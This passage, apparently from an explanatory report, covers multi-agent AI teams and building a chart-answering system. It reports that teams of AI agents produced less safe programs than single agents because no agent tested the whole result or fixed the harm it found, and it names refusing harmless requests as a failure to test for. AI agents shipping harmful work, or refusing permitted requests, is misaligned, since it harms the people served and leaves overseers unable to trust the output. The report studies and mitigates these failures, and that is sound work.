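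These behaviours explain most of the sepsis gap. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The analysis can't prove cause and effect, and the AI that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

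#### Remedies

Group chat helped some models, but reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, worked better. So did having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

On the sepsis task, the safety lead raised the team's safety score by 26.4 points, and the document raised it by 15.2. Together they raised it by 31.8, less than the sum of their separate gains, 41.6. The document had little effect on how often agents tested the program or found problems, so it probably made each agent more cautious in its own module. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender, and it worked best on consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead.

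These remedies made the teams choose more safety at a higher cost, but did not resolve the underlying conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Still, giving one agent both the duty to check the whole result and the authority to fix it is an easy precaution.

The agents in these teams shared a goal, but agents that serve different people may not, which could make a safety lead less effective. *Worse Together* (2026) examines how performance breaks down in teams of agents with several users.

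#### Agents, safety and images together

No published study appears to train a vision-language model for safety, put several copies of it in a team, and measure the team's safety and accuracy. SRPO comes closest, but its agents only prepare the training data, and the finished system is a single model. Anyone who builds such a team has to test it directly.

### An order for building a system

The order below starts with changes that are easy to test and reverse. Each addition has to meet these conditions:

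- On questions that the developer did not use to design it, it does better than spending the same amount on the existing system.
- It does not push harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests or confident errors above limits set in advance.
- Once it is in place, the earlier parts are still worth their cost.

Suppose a company wants a system that answers questions about charts in financial reports, such as how much a profit margin changed between two years. The developer collects 500 questions with answers that an analyst has checked, and sets aside another 500 for the final test. The figures below are invented.

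| System | Right answers | Cost per question | Right answers if the money goes to the previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One model at its best effort level | 410 | 4¢ | |
| 2. Add cropping and enlargement | 440 | 6¢ | 414 |
| 3. Add checks against the report's tables | 462 | 9¢ | 443 |
| 4. Add a vote over three runs | 466 | 27¢ | 468 |

The developer starts with one model, runs it several times on each question, and sorts the errors by cause. In this example, most errors come from the model misreading small labels and bars, so the developer first adds a method that improves its visual input.

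**Adding exact checks.** A text-recognition tool extracts the numbers, code does the arithmetic, and the system compares the result with tables elsewhere in the report. With these checks and no cropping, the system gets 450 questions right. Cropping then adds only 12 right answers, compared with 30 before the checks were added, because the checks catch many of the same misread numbers. Those 12 answers cost $10, or 83 cents each, which is probably worth paying if a wrong figure could reach an investor.

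**Voting is worth trying only if the remaining errors vary between runs.** In this example the errors mostly repeat, so voting does no better than more thinking effort at the same price, and the developer leaves it out.

**Abstention rule.** The system sends a question to an analyst when the chart and the table disagree. Suppose it sends 50 of 500 questions, 28 of which it would have answered wrongly. It then gives 440 right answers and ten wrong ones, which lowers the error rate among its answers from 7.6% to 2.2%. Any change to the model or the checks requires testing this rule again.

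Training the model is worthwhile if enough errors remain and the volume of use justifies it. The developer should mix safety examples into the last stage of training and repeat the safety tests afterwards. The tests should include risky combinations, such as an accurate sales chart and a request to change its scale, which together could mislead investors. They should also include ordinary requests to reformat a chart, so that a model can't pass by refusing them all.

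**Additional agents should come last.** They may help if a report is too long for one agent to read well. One agent should then be responsible for the whole answer, with access to the original charts and the authority to correct any part. Multiple agents should be kept only if they complete more whole reports correctly than a single agent at the same cost and do at least as well on the safety tests.
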